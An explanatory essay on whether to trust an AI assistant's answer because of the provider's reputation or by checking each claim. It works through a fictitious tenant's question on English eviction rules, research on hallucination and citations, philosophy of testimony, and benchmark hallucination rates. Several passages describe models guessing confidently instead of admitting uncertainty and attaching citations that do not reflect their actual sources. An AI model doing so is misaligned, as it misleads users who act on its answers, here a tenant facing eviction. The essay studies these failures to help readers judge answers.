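# Trusting AI answers: the provider's reputation or checks on individual claims

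## What are the two ways of trusting an AI answer?

There are two kinds of reason to trust an answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. The first is that the company or its model has a reputation for getting things right. The second is that somebody has checked, or could check, the individual claims against other evidence. People face the same choice with newspapers, doctors and encyclopaedias, but an AI assistant covers all of their subjects in the same fluent, even tone, and a single reply can mix true statements with false ones.

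Many people trust AI answers. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). On each of five subjects, including legal matters, between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of AI-generated information. These figures may overstate public trust, because 93% of the online panel had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the public in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite.

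### A tenant asks about notice

Suppose a tenant in England asks an assistant how much notice her private landlord must give before she has to move out. The Renters' Rights Act changed these rules on 1 May 2026, when it ended "no-fault" evictions. The answer below is fictitious, but the rules are real. It contains five claims, two of which link to GOV.UK, the British government's website. A claim here is one statement that can be true or false on its own.

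1. Your landlord must give you a legal reason for evicting you.
2. If you have done nothing wrong, the notice period is usually four months. (Link)
3. If you owe rent, it can be four weeks.
4. Your landlord cannot evict you during the first 12 months of the tenancy. (Link)
5. If you are still there when the notice runs out, your landlord has to go to court to remove you.

The tenant can believe all five claims because of whose assistant it is. She would reason that this company's assistant is usually right, so this answer is probably right. She is relying on provider reputation. The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system and puts its name to it, and its reputation is what people believe about its general reliability, whether from experience, ratings, hearsay or a familiar logo. This inference takes no time, but it gives her no reason to treat claim 4 differently from claim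 2.

Or she can check the claims herself. Per-claim verification means checking a particular claim against evidence that does not come from the system that made it, so asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count. She opens the first link, the GOV.UK page *Evicting tenants in England*, and finds that four months is indeed the usual period for a tenant who is not at fault. The page also supports claims 1 and 5. Claim 3 has no link, so she has to find a source. GOV.UK's *Grounds for possession* gives four weeks for every ground that concerns unpaid rent, and *Section 8 notices*, from the housing charity Shelter, gives the same figure.

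The second link, given as the source for claim 4, leads to the *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants*, which contradicts the claim. During the first 12 months, a landlord cannot evict a tenant in order to sell the property or move into it, but this rule does not protect a tenant who owes rent. If she is eight months into the tenancy and three months behind, her landlord can give four weeks' notice and then apply for a possession order, which the court must grant if she still owes that much at the hearing. The assistant's answer left out this limit on the protection. Its other four claims are right.

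All five claims also assume that she has an assured periodic tenancy, the rolling kind that most private tenants in England now have. If she lodges in her landlord's home, claims 2 and 5 are false. According to the GOV.UK guide *Private renting for tenants*, she is then entitled only to "reasonable notice", which has no fixed length, and her landlord can evict her without going to court.

Real assistants do make mistakes in this area of law. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reported a test in which an English estate agency asked three assistants what to look for in a flat to rent. Only Claude, Anthropic's assistant, mentioned that rolling tenancies had replaced fixed terms in England. Google's AI Mode advised checking whether the lease was fixed-term or rolling, and ChatGPT, in advice it labelled as UK-wide, suggested checking for break clauses. One question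 is thin evidence about any of the three systems, but it does show that well-known assistants can give tenants different accounts of the law.

### How a system produces an answer and its links

Every such assistant is built on a language model. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text to assign probabilities to possible continuations of a passage, a stage called pretraining. The model then uses those probabilities to generate a reply piece by piece, without drawing on a store of verified facts. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would produce some hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors.

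Kalai and colleagues relate generating text to sorting plausible statements into true and false. Any language model can do this sorting, if imperfectly, by counting a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Where the sorting goes wrong, the model must be giving probability to false statements, and the researchers prove that its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the sorting is bound to fail for people who hardly appear in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text occur exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. The researchers asked one leading open model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

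A second stage of training could teach the model to abstain, that is, to say it does not know instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests for slow progress on this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They propose a penalty of *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1−*p*)*t*/(1−*t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing scores better than abstaining only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Training can also reward abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers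 considerably, with little loss of performance in larger models.

Unlike birthdays, notice periods appear on many web pages, but most of those pages are now out of date. A model trained mostly on text from before May 2026 is likely to give the old rule.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. The system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the British government's assistant does this. Its engineers filter GOV.UK for authoritative and current pages and split them into sections. A search matches the question to sections by meaning, and a second ranking favours the more current ones. The model writes an answer from these sections and cites them, and a final filter screens the answer before the user sees it.

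Errors can enter at each stage. The search may return a superseded page, or one about lodgers. It may also return nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model trained on ordinary tests still has an incentive to guess in that case. Even when the search returns the right page, the model may drop a condition while rewording it, as in claim 4. The Government Digital Service therefore scores groundedness (whether a response strictly follows the retrieved text) separately from factual accuracy. An answer that faithfully reproduces the wrong page scores well on groundedness and badly on accuracy.

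Adding links is another separate step, and systems do it in different ways. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that write citations along with the sentences to models that draft the answer first and attach sources afterwards. It found a trade-off between how much of an answer carries citations and how many of the citations are correct, and the quality of retrieval mattered most under both methods. Attaching links afterwards can lead to links to passages that resemble a sentence without implying it, which *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found to be the most common fault in two such systems of the time.

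Citations that a model adds while writing can also mislead. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small open model five passages and had it cite one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words of that answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the question again. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the four words were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it gave the same correct answer but cited that summary. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14% and 15% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on questions about general web pages. The model is much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, and the test measures how easily an altered passage attracts a citation, rather than how often ordinary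 citations mislead.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the page supports the sentence, from faithful ones, where the answer actually depended on the page. A citation can be correct without being faithful. This matters for claim-level provenance, which attaches to each claim a record of the source, passage, data or computation it came from. A link that the system found after writing the sentence does not record where the sentence came from, though it may still be a good place for the tenant to look.

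### Support and truth, reputation and record

A source supports a claim when the claim follows from a fair reading of the source, but a supported claim can still be false. In late April 2026, GOV.UK's *Evicting tenants in England* still described the old procedure, under which a landlord could give two months' notice without a reason. An assistant that retrieved a saved copy could write "your landlord needs no reason and must give you two months" and link to the copy. The copy would fully support that claim, even though it stopped being true on 1 May.

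A link to an accurate page can also make a true claim look false. Suppose the link for claim 2, which is true, had led to *Assured periodic tenancies*, another current GOV.UK guide. That guide gives the minimum as "usually at least 2 months" and up to four in some cases, which would have seemed to contradict the claim. The tenant could settle the question with the ground-by-ground list: four months if the landlord wants to sell or move in, and two for rarer cases, such as a house needed for a minister of religion.

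Trust is also different from reliance. Trust is a person's belief that a system or an answer is reliable, and reliance is acting on the answer, whatever the person says about trusting it. A tenant who distrusts the assistant may still act on its answer because the notice expires on Friday, and one who trusts it may still ring Shelter to check. Enock and Margetts asked about trust, and a survey of trust can't show how often people check answers before acting on them. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, as the tenant would if she believed claim 4 and ignored the notice.

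Reputation is most easily confused with track record. A track record is the measured share of past answers that were right, while a reputation is what people believe about them. GOV.UK Chat's reputation draws on the government's name. For its track record, the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every GOV.UK standard for published content. Many of the failures answered only part of a question. The agency measured its own product, which is a reason for some caution, but readers can examine and dispute a figure with a method behind it in a way they can't with a reputation. The government's name is also an unclear guide to the product because GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude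 models.

### Choosing a system and believing a claim

Choosing an AI system and deciding whether to believe one of its answers are separate decisions that call for different evidence, though people often treat the first as settling the second. The choice of an assistant affects many future answers that nobody has seen yet, so averages are the right thing to look at, along with price and speed. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. If that holds up, the tenant has a good reason to ask her question there first, but she can't tell from the score whether her answer is in the 90% or the 10%.

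When the tenant decides whether to believe claim 4, she is judging one sentence, and the most direct evidence is the guidance on evictions. She can sensibly keep using an assistant after catching this mistake if the alternatives are worse. It can also be sensible to accept a claim from an assistant with a poor record once she has found the claim on the government's page. The stakes differ too, because an advice charity choosing an assistant for its staff has to consider thousands of conversations, while the tenant's decision about claim 4 affects her only home.

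Outside ratings are one intermediate ground for belief, between relying on the provider's name and making a full check. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle the questions that citizens ask about government. The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, warned of high levels of inconsistency in current systems. In July 2026, Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reported a trial by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which found GOV.UK Chat helpful for pointing people to the right pages but thought its accuracy might still be limited. Ratings like these are independent of the provider, which reputation often is not, but they describe the system in general and don't show whether claim 4 is correct.

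A system's stated confidence can apply to a single claim, so an assistant might mark claim 4 as less certain than claim 2. But that confidence comes from the same process that produced the claim, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right, in part because training rewards confident replies. Stated doubt is therefore probably more useful to the tenant than stated certainty.

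A reader may also rely on the reputation of whoever published the cited page. The GOV.UK address under claim 4 makes the claim seem somewhat more trustworthy, even if the tenant never opens the link. GOV.UK has earned its reputation on tenancy law, but the assistant wrote the claim, so she has to read the page to check it. Even then she is trusting the page, because she has not read the Act. She now relies on the reputation of the government department responsible for the rules, rather than that of a company that sells answers on everything.

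## Is it reasonable to believe a source without checking what it says?

When the tenant accepts claim 4 because the assistant said it, she does much the same thing as people who believe a doctor or a newspaper. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, their term for anything people tell one another in speech or writing. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes from testimony, and so does everyone's knowledge of their own date of birth.

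Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe what a source says. Reductionists think a hearer needs evidence from her own experience that testimony is reliable, so her justification for believing a report rests on perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists think she may believe what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it. C. A. J. Coady was using both terms by 1973, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*.

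### Evidence or entitlement

David Hume gave the classic reductionist argument in 1748, in *Of Miracles*:

1. People can infer one matter of fact from another only because they have found the two going together in experience.
2. Nobody can see, in advance of experience, any connection between a report and the fact it reports.
3. So a report deserves belief only as far as experience has shown reports of that kind to match the facts.

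Hume tells his reader to weigh the cases that favour a report against those that count against it, and to believe the report in proportion to how far the first outweigh the second. He is suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. Manner is a poor guide with an AI assistant, because its tone is even. Hume also gives a report less weight the more unusual the reported fact is, and this test still works with an AI assistant because it concerns the fact rather than the witness. He recalls a Roman saying that some stories would be incredible even from Cato.

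In 1764 Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and professor, argued that trust in what others say is part of human nature, like reliance on the senses. If trust came from experience, he reasoned, it would grow with experience. But he thought it was strongest in small children, who have almost no experience, and weakened only as they met with deceit. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) explains that Reid believed God had given people two matching dispositions, one to tell the truth and one to believe what others say, so that people are entitled to their trust as well as prone to it. The philosopher Tyler Burge has defended a version without the theology, in which a person may accept anything that is intelligible to him and presented as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to.

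Reid's premise about children now looks doubtful. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which 16-month-olds notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. Adults are not simply credulous either. Daniel Gilbert's team showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggests that people accept first and reject later. But it makes no difference to anyone whether a Monishna is a star. When another team used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

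The more serious objection is that a right to believe sources by default makes gullibility reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a notebook that aliens drop on Earth. It appears to be written in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the report but also no reason to believe it, and believing it seems foolish.

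Coady argues that Hume's view requires people to have checked for themselves that reports generally match the facts. Nobody has the time or means to do this for history, medicine and biology, and checking Alice's report by asking Bill leaves Bill's report unchecked. Yet people plainly know a great deal about these subjects, so the requirement must be too strong.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, offers a partial answer. The first reports a child hears are about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and she can see that the speaker sees them too. She may therefore learn early, from her own experience, that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not insist on the point, and it is hard to see how it would apply to medicine.

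Coady's argument shows only that nobody can check most of what they believe, which doesn't rule out checking a particular claim that matters. The tenant could never verify everything she has read about English law, but she can read the page on evictions in a few minutes.

Elizabeth Fricker takes a middle position, often called local reductionism. She argues that testimony is too mixed to be reliable or unreliable as a whole, since the same friends may be excellent sources on their own taste in music and poor ones on politics. But a hearer can often judge how reliable one speaker is on one subject. If hearers did not have to make this judgement, they could reasonably believe any anonymous blogger. Fricker concludes that an adult should have grounds, beyond other people's say-so, for thinking a speaker trustworthy on a particular occasion, and should stay alert for signs to the contrary. She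 exempts young children, who could not meet this requirement.

The main difficulty is that people may be bad at this kind of monitoring. Sperber and colleagues summarise research in which even trained observers struggle to spot lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. If people can't monitor well, then under Fricker's condition far fewer of their beliefs are justified than they suppose. An AI assistant gives people even less to monitor because it has no face, and its false answers are usually errors rather than lies.

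These positions differ most when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker, as with a passer-by giving directions. They differ less over AI assistants, because anyone who knows that language models hallucinate already has the kind of reason for doubt that suspends Burge's default, at least on subjects where hallucination is likely. So even on an anti-reductionist view, the tenant needs some evidence of how reliable the assistant is on tenancy law, which is roughly what Hume and Fricker would require.

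### What a layperson can know about an expert

That evidence is harder to get when the source knows far more than the hearer. John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons, can't judge how well they support the conclusion, and doesn't know the objections or the answers to them. Hardwig still thought she could gain knowledge this way.

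Goldman replies that a person may lack the expert's reasons and yet have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert has good ones. Imagine sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. If you open your eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you have learned something important about the descriptions without checking a single one. Goldman asks what a layperson could learn of this sort when two experts disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

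1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. the agreement of other experts;
3. other experts' appraisals of their competence, including formal credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

All five exist in some form for an AI provider, though several are weak.

Goldman thinks arguments can help a layperson even when she can't follow them. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, polished replies are a much weaker sign of knowledge, because debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Language models produce polished replies in quantity and can argue fluently for a false claim, so an assistant's arguments are useful mainly where the tenant can test a step herself, for instance by opening a link.

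Agreement is the natural thing to try next, since asking a second assistant takes seconds. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out when it helps. Call the claim H and the sources X and Y. Hearing X assert H multiplies the odds on H by

P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false).

Hearing Y agree then multiplies the odds by a second ratio:

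P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false).

If Y copies X every time, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so its agreement adds nothing. The same holds if Y repeats X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. Y's agreement is evidence that X is right only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Suppose the tenant initially gives claim 4 a 50% chance of being true, and an assistant would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. If the assistant makes the claim, her confidence should rise to 75%. If a second assistant with the same rates and independent mistakes also makes it, her confidence should rise to 90%, but it should stay at 75% if the second assistant would repeat the first regardless. Two assistants may well be closer to repeating each other than to being independent.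 GOV.UK Chat and Claude share a model, and developers probably trained even different models on much of the same web text. The assistants' searches may also find the same outdated page.

Credentials are a reason to trust doctors because examiners who know medicine have tested them. An AI assistant's nearest equivalents are its scores on standard tests and outside ratings like those from the Open Data Institute, but none of these is a qualification in housing law.

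On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. AI companies have a similar interest in favourable accounts of their own systems, so there is good reason to discount what they publish about accuracy. That interest gives her little reason to doubt claim 4, because no provider gains from misleading her about a 12-month rule. It also doesn't help her choose among commercial assistants, since every seller has the same interest.

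Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, but it's unclear how a layperson who can't judge answers in the expert's field could tell which past answers were right. His solution is that she may later be able to check a statement she can't check now. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have named the repair can tell that the car now runs.

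Some of an assistant's answers pass this test, since users can see whether code runs or a recipe works. But a wrong statement about notice may come to light only when a possession claim reaches court, and many wrong answers never come to light. Users who rely on their own experience will therefore tend to overestimate an assistant's accuracy. Measured records avoid this bias, though it is often unclear which past questions are similar enough to the present one to count (the reference-class problem).

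Using Goldman's evidence also takes some knowledge. The tenant has to know something about how developers built two assistants before discounting the assistants' agreement. Hardwig's word "blind" is therefore too strong, but it is nearly right for a user who knows a provider only by its name.

### Watching the source and watching the content

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. Some of these mechanisms concern the source (whom to believe) and others the content (what to believe). They draw this distinction for all human communication, and the contrast between trusting a provider and checking a claim is a special case of it.

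The researchers regard vigilance as compatible with trust. People walk through a crowd confident that nobody will collide with them, and this confidence is justified because everyone keeps a slight, mostly unconscious watch on everyone else. On this account, it can be reasonable for people to believe a source without investigating, as long as they keep monitoring in the background and pay closer attention when something looks wrong.

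Being vigilant towards a source means judging whether the speaker is competent and whether she is benevolent, meaning that she wants to share what she knows. Both vary with the circumstances. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Tracking this for every speaker and topic is hard, so people rely on general impressions, which form very fast. In one study, people judged the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their judgements correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. A provider's reputation is also a general impression. The same company name appears on an answer about eviction and an answer about pasta, although the system may be much better at one than the other.

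People check what they are told mainly by whether it fits with what they already believe. Understanding a statement brings some related beliefs to mind, so noticing a contradiction takes little extra effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know how long medical training takes, so you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. If you decide that Lucy is wrong, you may also trust her less next time, so your judgement of a claim can affect the reputation of its source.

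This ordinary coherence check falls well short of per-claim verification, because it draws only on what the hearer already believes. A tenant who has never heard of the 12-month rule will find nothing odd in claim 4, and she would need outside evidence to catch the mistake. Hearers can catch mistakes on familiar subjects this way, but they will miss plausible ones on unfamiliar subjects, and people mostly ask an assistant questions because they don't know the answer.

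Reputation is also weak evidence once it spreads beyond people who know the source. In a village, gossip about a liar draws on many people's dealings with him. Sperber and colleagues point out that on a larger scale, people pass on reputations they can't assess and often accept them only because others do. As Goldman's point about copied opinions implies, hearing that an assistant is reliable from ten people who all heard it from the same advertisement is like hearing it once. Institutions can do better by organising checks, as courts do with cross-examination and universities do with exams.

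The researchers considered Google's search engine a new case of the same problem, since people rely on its rankings without knowing how it produces them. They thought this reliance fairly reasonable. People had adopted the search engine because it worked, and they treated a high rank as a reason to look at a page first. They could then judge the page for themselves. An assistant that merges several pages into one answer makes it easy to skip that judgement. Even when the answer links to those pages, readers can judge them only by opening the links.

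### Is an AI answer testimony?

Hume, Reid, Coady and Fricker were writing about people, and philosophers now disagree about whether their theories apply to AI. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three common reasons for thinking that a machine can't testify. First, a testifier must intend to tell somebody something, and machines are usually thought to have no intentions. Second, she must be answerable for the truth of what she says, whereas people who get a false result from a computer blame the programmer or the user. Third, a hearer must be able to trust her in the full sense, so that a lie would be a betrayal and not just a disappointment, as a machine's failure would be.

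All three can be disputed. Coady counts a private diary as testimony to whoever later reads it, even though its writer never meant to inform them. Green argues that some beliefs acquired from machines are ordinary testimonial beliefs, because the hearer uses the same abilities, has the same experience and ends up believing the same kind of thing as when a person tells them something. Fricker disagrees and calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who learns that an announcement is automated still has good grounds for believing the train times. So a person could learn from a machine even if it does not testify.

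The obvious alternative, treating the answer as an instrument reading, has two problems. A driver believes a fuel gauge because the amount of petrol in the tank moves the needle, and because the gauge has been right before. But an assistant produces sentences, and Freiman objects in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) that theories of instruments concentrate on signs and indicators. The causal link is also much looser in a language model. The law on notice periods, for example, influences the answer only through what people have written about it, some of it out of date.

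Freiman therefore proposes a separate category for beliefs that come from technologies that talk, and in his work on AI-testimony he sets conditions for it. The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must have generated it without direct human involvement, and the user must experience it as something like hearing from a person. If a chatbot looks up how many vaccine doses have been given so far and reports the figure, its answer qualifies. A recorded instruction played by a defibrillator does not qualify, nor does a message from your brother that your phone reads out, because your brother is still the source of the message.

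These conditions separate the cases clearly, but they have little to do with accuracy. The recorded instruction is probably more reliable than most chatbot answers, and a chatbot's resemblance to a person, if anything, encourages people to trust it more than is warranted.

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds a problem within the instrument category and argues that testimony alone doesn't cover all the ways people use conversational AI, so it classifies the resulting beliefs by something other than the AI's properties. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, places Freiman and Rico Hauswald in a "Revisionary Stance", whose followers adapt old concepts to AI or invent new ones. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and the tenant doesn't need them to. The categories matter to her because each one makes a different reputation relevant.

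If an AI answer is like a thermometer reading, the model's accuracy on that kind of question is what matters. The provider's reputation is a rough substitute for that accuracy, just as a manufacturer's reputation is for an untested thermometer. If the assistant is passing on someone else's testimony, as the phone passes on the brother's message, the cited author's reputation matters instead. This second comparison fits an answer that quotes GOV.UK word for word, but it fits claim 4 poorly because the assistant put the guidance into its own words.

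If the answer is some kind of testimony, somebody must be responsible for it, and Freiman traces that responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system. The many people involved include those who wrote the training text, trained the model and built the search, and he leaves open how they should share the responsibility. The provider is still the easiest to hold to account. Hume trusted witnesses partly because people feel shame when caught in a falsehood. A model probably feels no shame, but its provider can lose customers, which gives the provider a motive to keep average accuracy high. However, misleading a single tenant about a 12-month rule will barely affect that average.

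## What does a provider's record tell you about one answer?

Suppose an independent tester has scored thousands of the assistant's claims and found that 95% of them are true. That track record is better evidence than most users of any assistant have, but the tenant still has to work out what it implies about claim 4.

### From an average to one answer

An answer usually makes several claims. If each has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, about 40% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). So will about 23% of five-claim answers, like the tenant's, and 64% of twenty-claim answers. For 95% of ten-claim answers to be free of errors, the assistant would have to be right on about 99.5% of individual claims.

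It therefore matters whether a tester counts claims or whole answers. The Government Digital Service's 90% figure for GOV.UK Chat is a share of whole answers. If each answer made five claims with independent errors, about 98% of the claims would be correct.

Errors are often not independent. When a search returns an outdated page, several claims from that page will probably be wrong together. If 95% of a provider's claims are correct and each answer makes ten claims, 5% of answers could be entirely wrong and the rest entirely right, or half could contain one error each and the other half none. A user who knows only the 95% figure therefore can't tell how often a complete answer is right.

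An average also mixes easy questions with hard ones. Suppose 90% of questions are common ones, which the assistant answers correctly 98% of the time, and the other 10% are obscure ones, which it answers correctly 68% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95. But the chance of error on an obscure question is 32%, sixteen times the chance on a common one, and obscure questions account for nearly two-thirds of all errors. These numbers are invented, but Kalai and colleagues predict this pattern in their work on rare facts.

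Someone who mostly asks common questions will find the assistant nearly always right, and will probably expect the same when she asks an obscure one. It isn't obvious which kind the tenant has asked. Many renters ask how much notice they get, but far fewer ask how rent arrears affect a 12-month protection that began in May 2026.

### Which past answers count?

Claim 4 belongs to many groups of claims. It is a claim by one company's assistant, a claim by the assistant's current version, a claim about law, a claim about English tenancy law, and a general rule with an exception missing. The reference-class problem arises again here because the assistant's accuracy may differ between these groups, so the tenant's estimate for claim 4 may depend on which group she picks.

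The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but narrower classes soon have too little data. If an assistant answers 24 of 25 tenancy questions correctly, it scores 96%, but its long-run accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. The narrowest class contains only claim 4. Accuracy in that class is either 0% or 100%, and the tenant can find out which only by checking the claim.

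Epistemologists face a version of this difficulty called the generality problem. Goldman's reliabilism holds that a belief is justified when a reliable process has produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected in "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998) that any process belongs to many types. For example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. Her process belongs to several types, including using eyesight, looking through glass in good light, and identifying a tree species by the shape of its leaves. These types differ in reliability, so we can't use the theory to decide whether Smith's belief is justified without a principled way to choose which type counts.

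One reply, from James Beebe in 2004, is to use the broadest class of cases that no relevant factor divides further. On this view, a tester should keep dividing cases until further division no longer changes the accuracy. Philosophers still dispute whether this rescues reliabilism, but the rule is useful for judging an AI system because testers can investigate whether to group answers by brand, model version, topic or question type.

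A provider's brand is too broad a basis for judging one answer, because the models behind it can change within weeks. In November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. In September OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. A newer version can also be worse at a particular job. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Sol, gained two points on the firm's general index but lost 14 on a question-answering test for coding assistants, where it was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts. The tenant's assistant made the same kind of mistake in claim 4, though on a very different subject.

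### Ability and restraint

A provider can also deserve its reputation for building systems that answer many questions correctly, even if those systems seldom abstain from questions they can't answer correctly. People usually hear about the first quality, ability, because headline rankings mostly measure it, but the second, restraint, has a large effect on whether a given answer is true.

Artificial Analysis measures both with a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Models answer each one once, without tools such as web search, and may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

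incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false, because the calculation leaves out everything the model got right. It also leaves out lucky guesses, since they count as correct answers.

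The leading models differ widely on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that knows more can still give less reliable answers, as an example with invented knowledge rates shows. Model A knows the answers to 80 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 20, so it gives about 92 answers, of which about 12 are wrong. Model B knows only 70 and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 30, so it gives about 71 answers, of which about 1.2 are wrong. An answer from Model A is therefore wrong about one time in eight, compared with one time in 59 for Model B.

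Model B is more cautious and leaves 29 questions unanswered, compared with only eight for Model A. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models score almost the same, with 68.2 points for A and 68.8 for B. Model A is better for someone who wants ideas and will test them anyway, while Model B is better for a tenant deciding whether to move out.

The real results look much like the invented ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and its published scores imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Leaving out responses that are neither right nor wrong, about 87% of its answers are right. Gemini 4 Argon gets only 48% of the questions right but about 2% wrong, so the same calculation gives about 96%. The questions are hard, and both models should do better on everyday ones.

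Combining accuracy and restraint in one score can make very different models look alike. On the September version of the test, Argon got 50% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives their net scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones, as 42 and 43. The firm's overall ranking of models takes 10% of its score from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% from restraint, according to its description of its methods. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in that ranking in November despite a hallucination rate of 59%. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that always abstained would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had the third-lowest rate of all, though it knows far less than the large models.

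A provider's restraint relative to its competitors can also change within months. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy of any model. The questions have changed since then, so the percentages can't be compared with the autumn ones, but the order can. Anthropic's model showed more restraint than Google's in April and much less in October. Someone who chose a provider for its caution in the spring would have had an out-of-date reason by the autumn.

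A model's rate also varies with its setting. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, which allows it to reason for longer, and 4% at medium effort. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% when the firm revised its question set, although the model kept the same name. A tester following Beebe's rule would therefore separate cases by version, setting and kind of question, and ordinary users rarely know all three.

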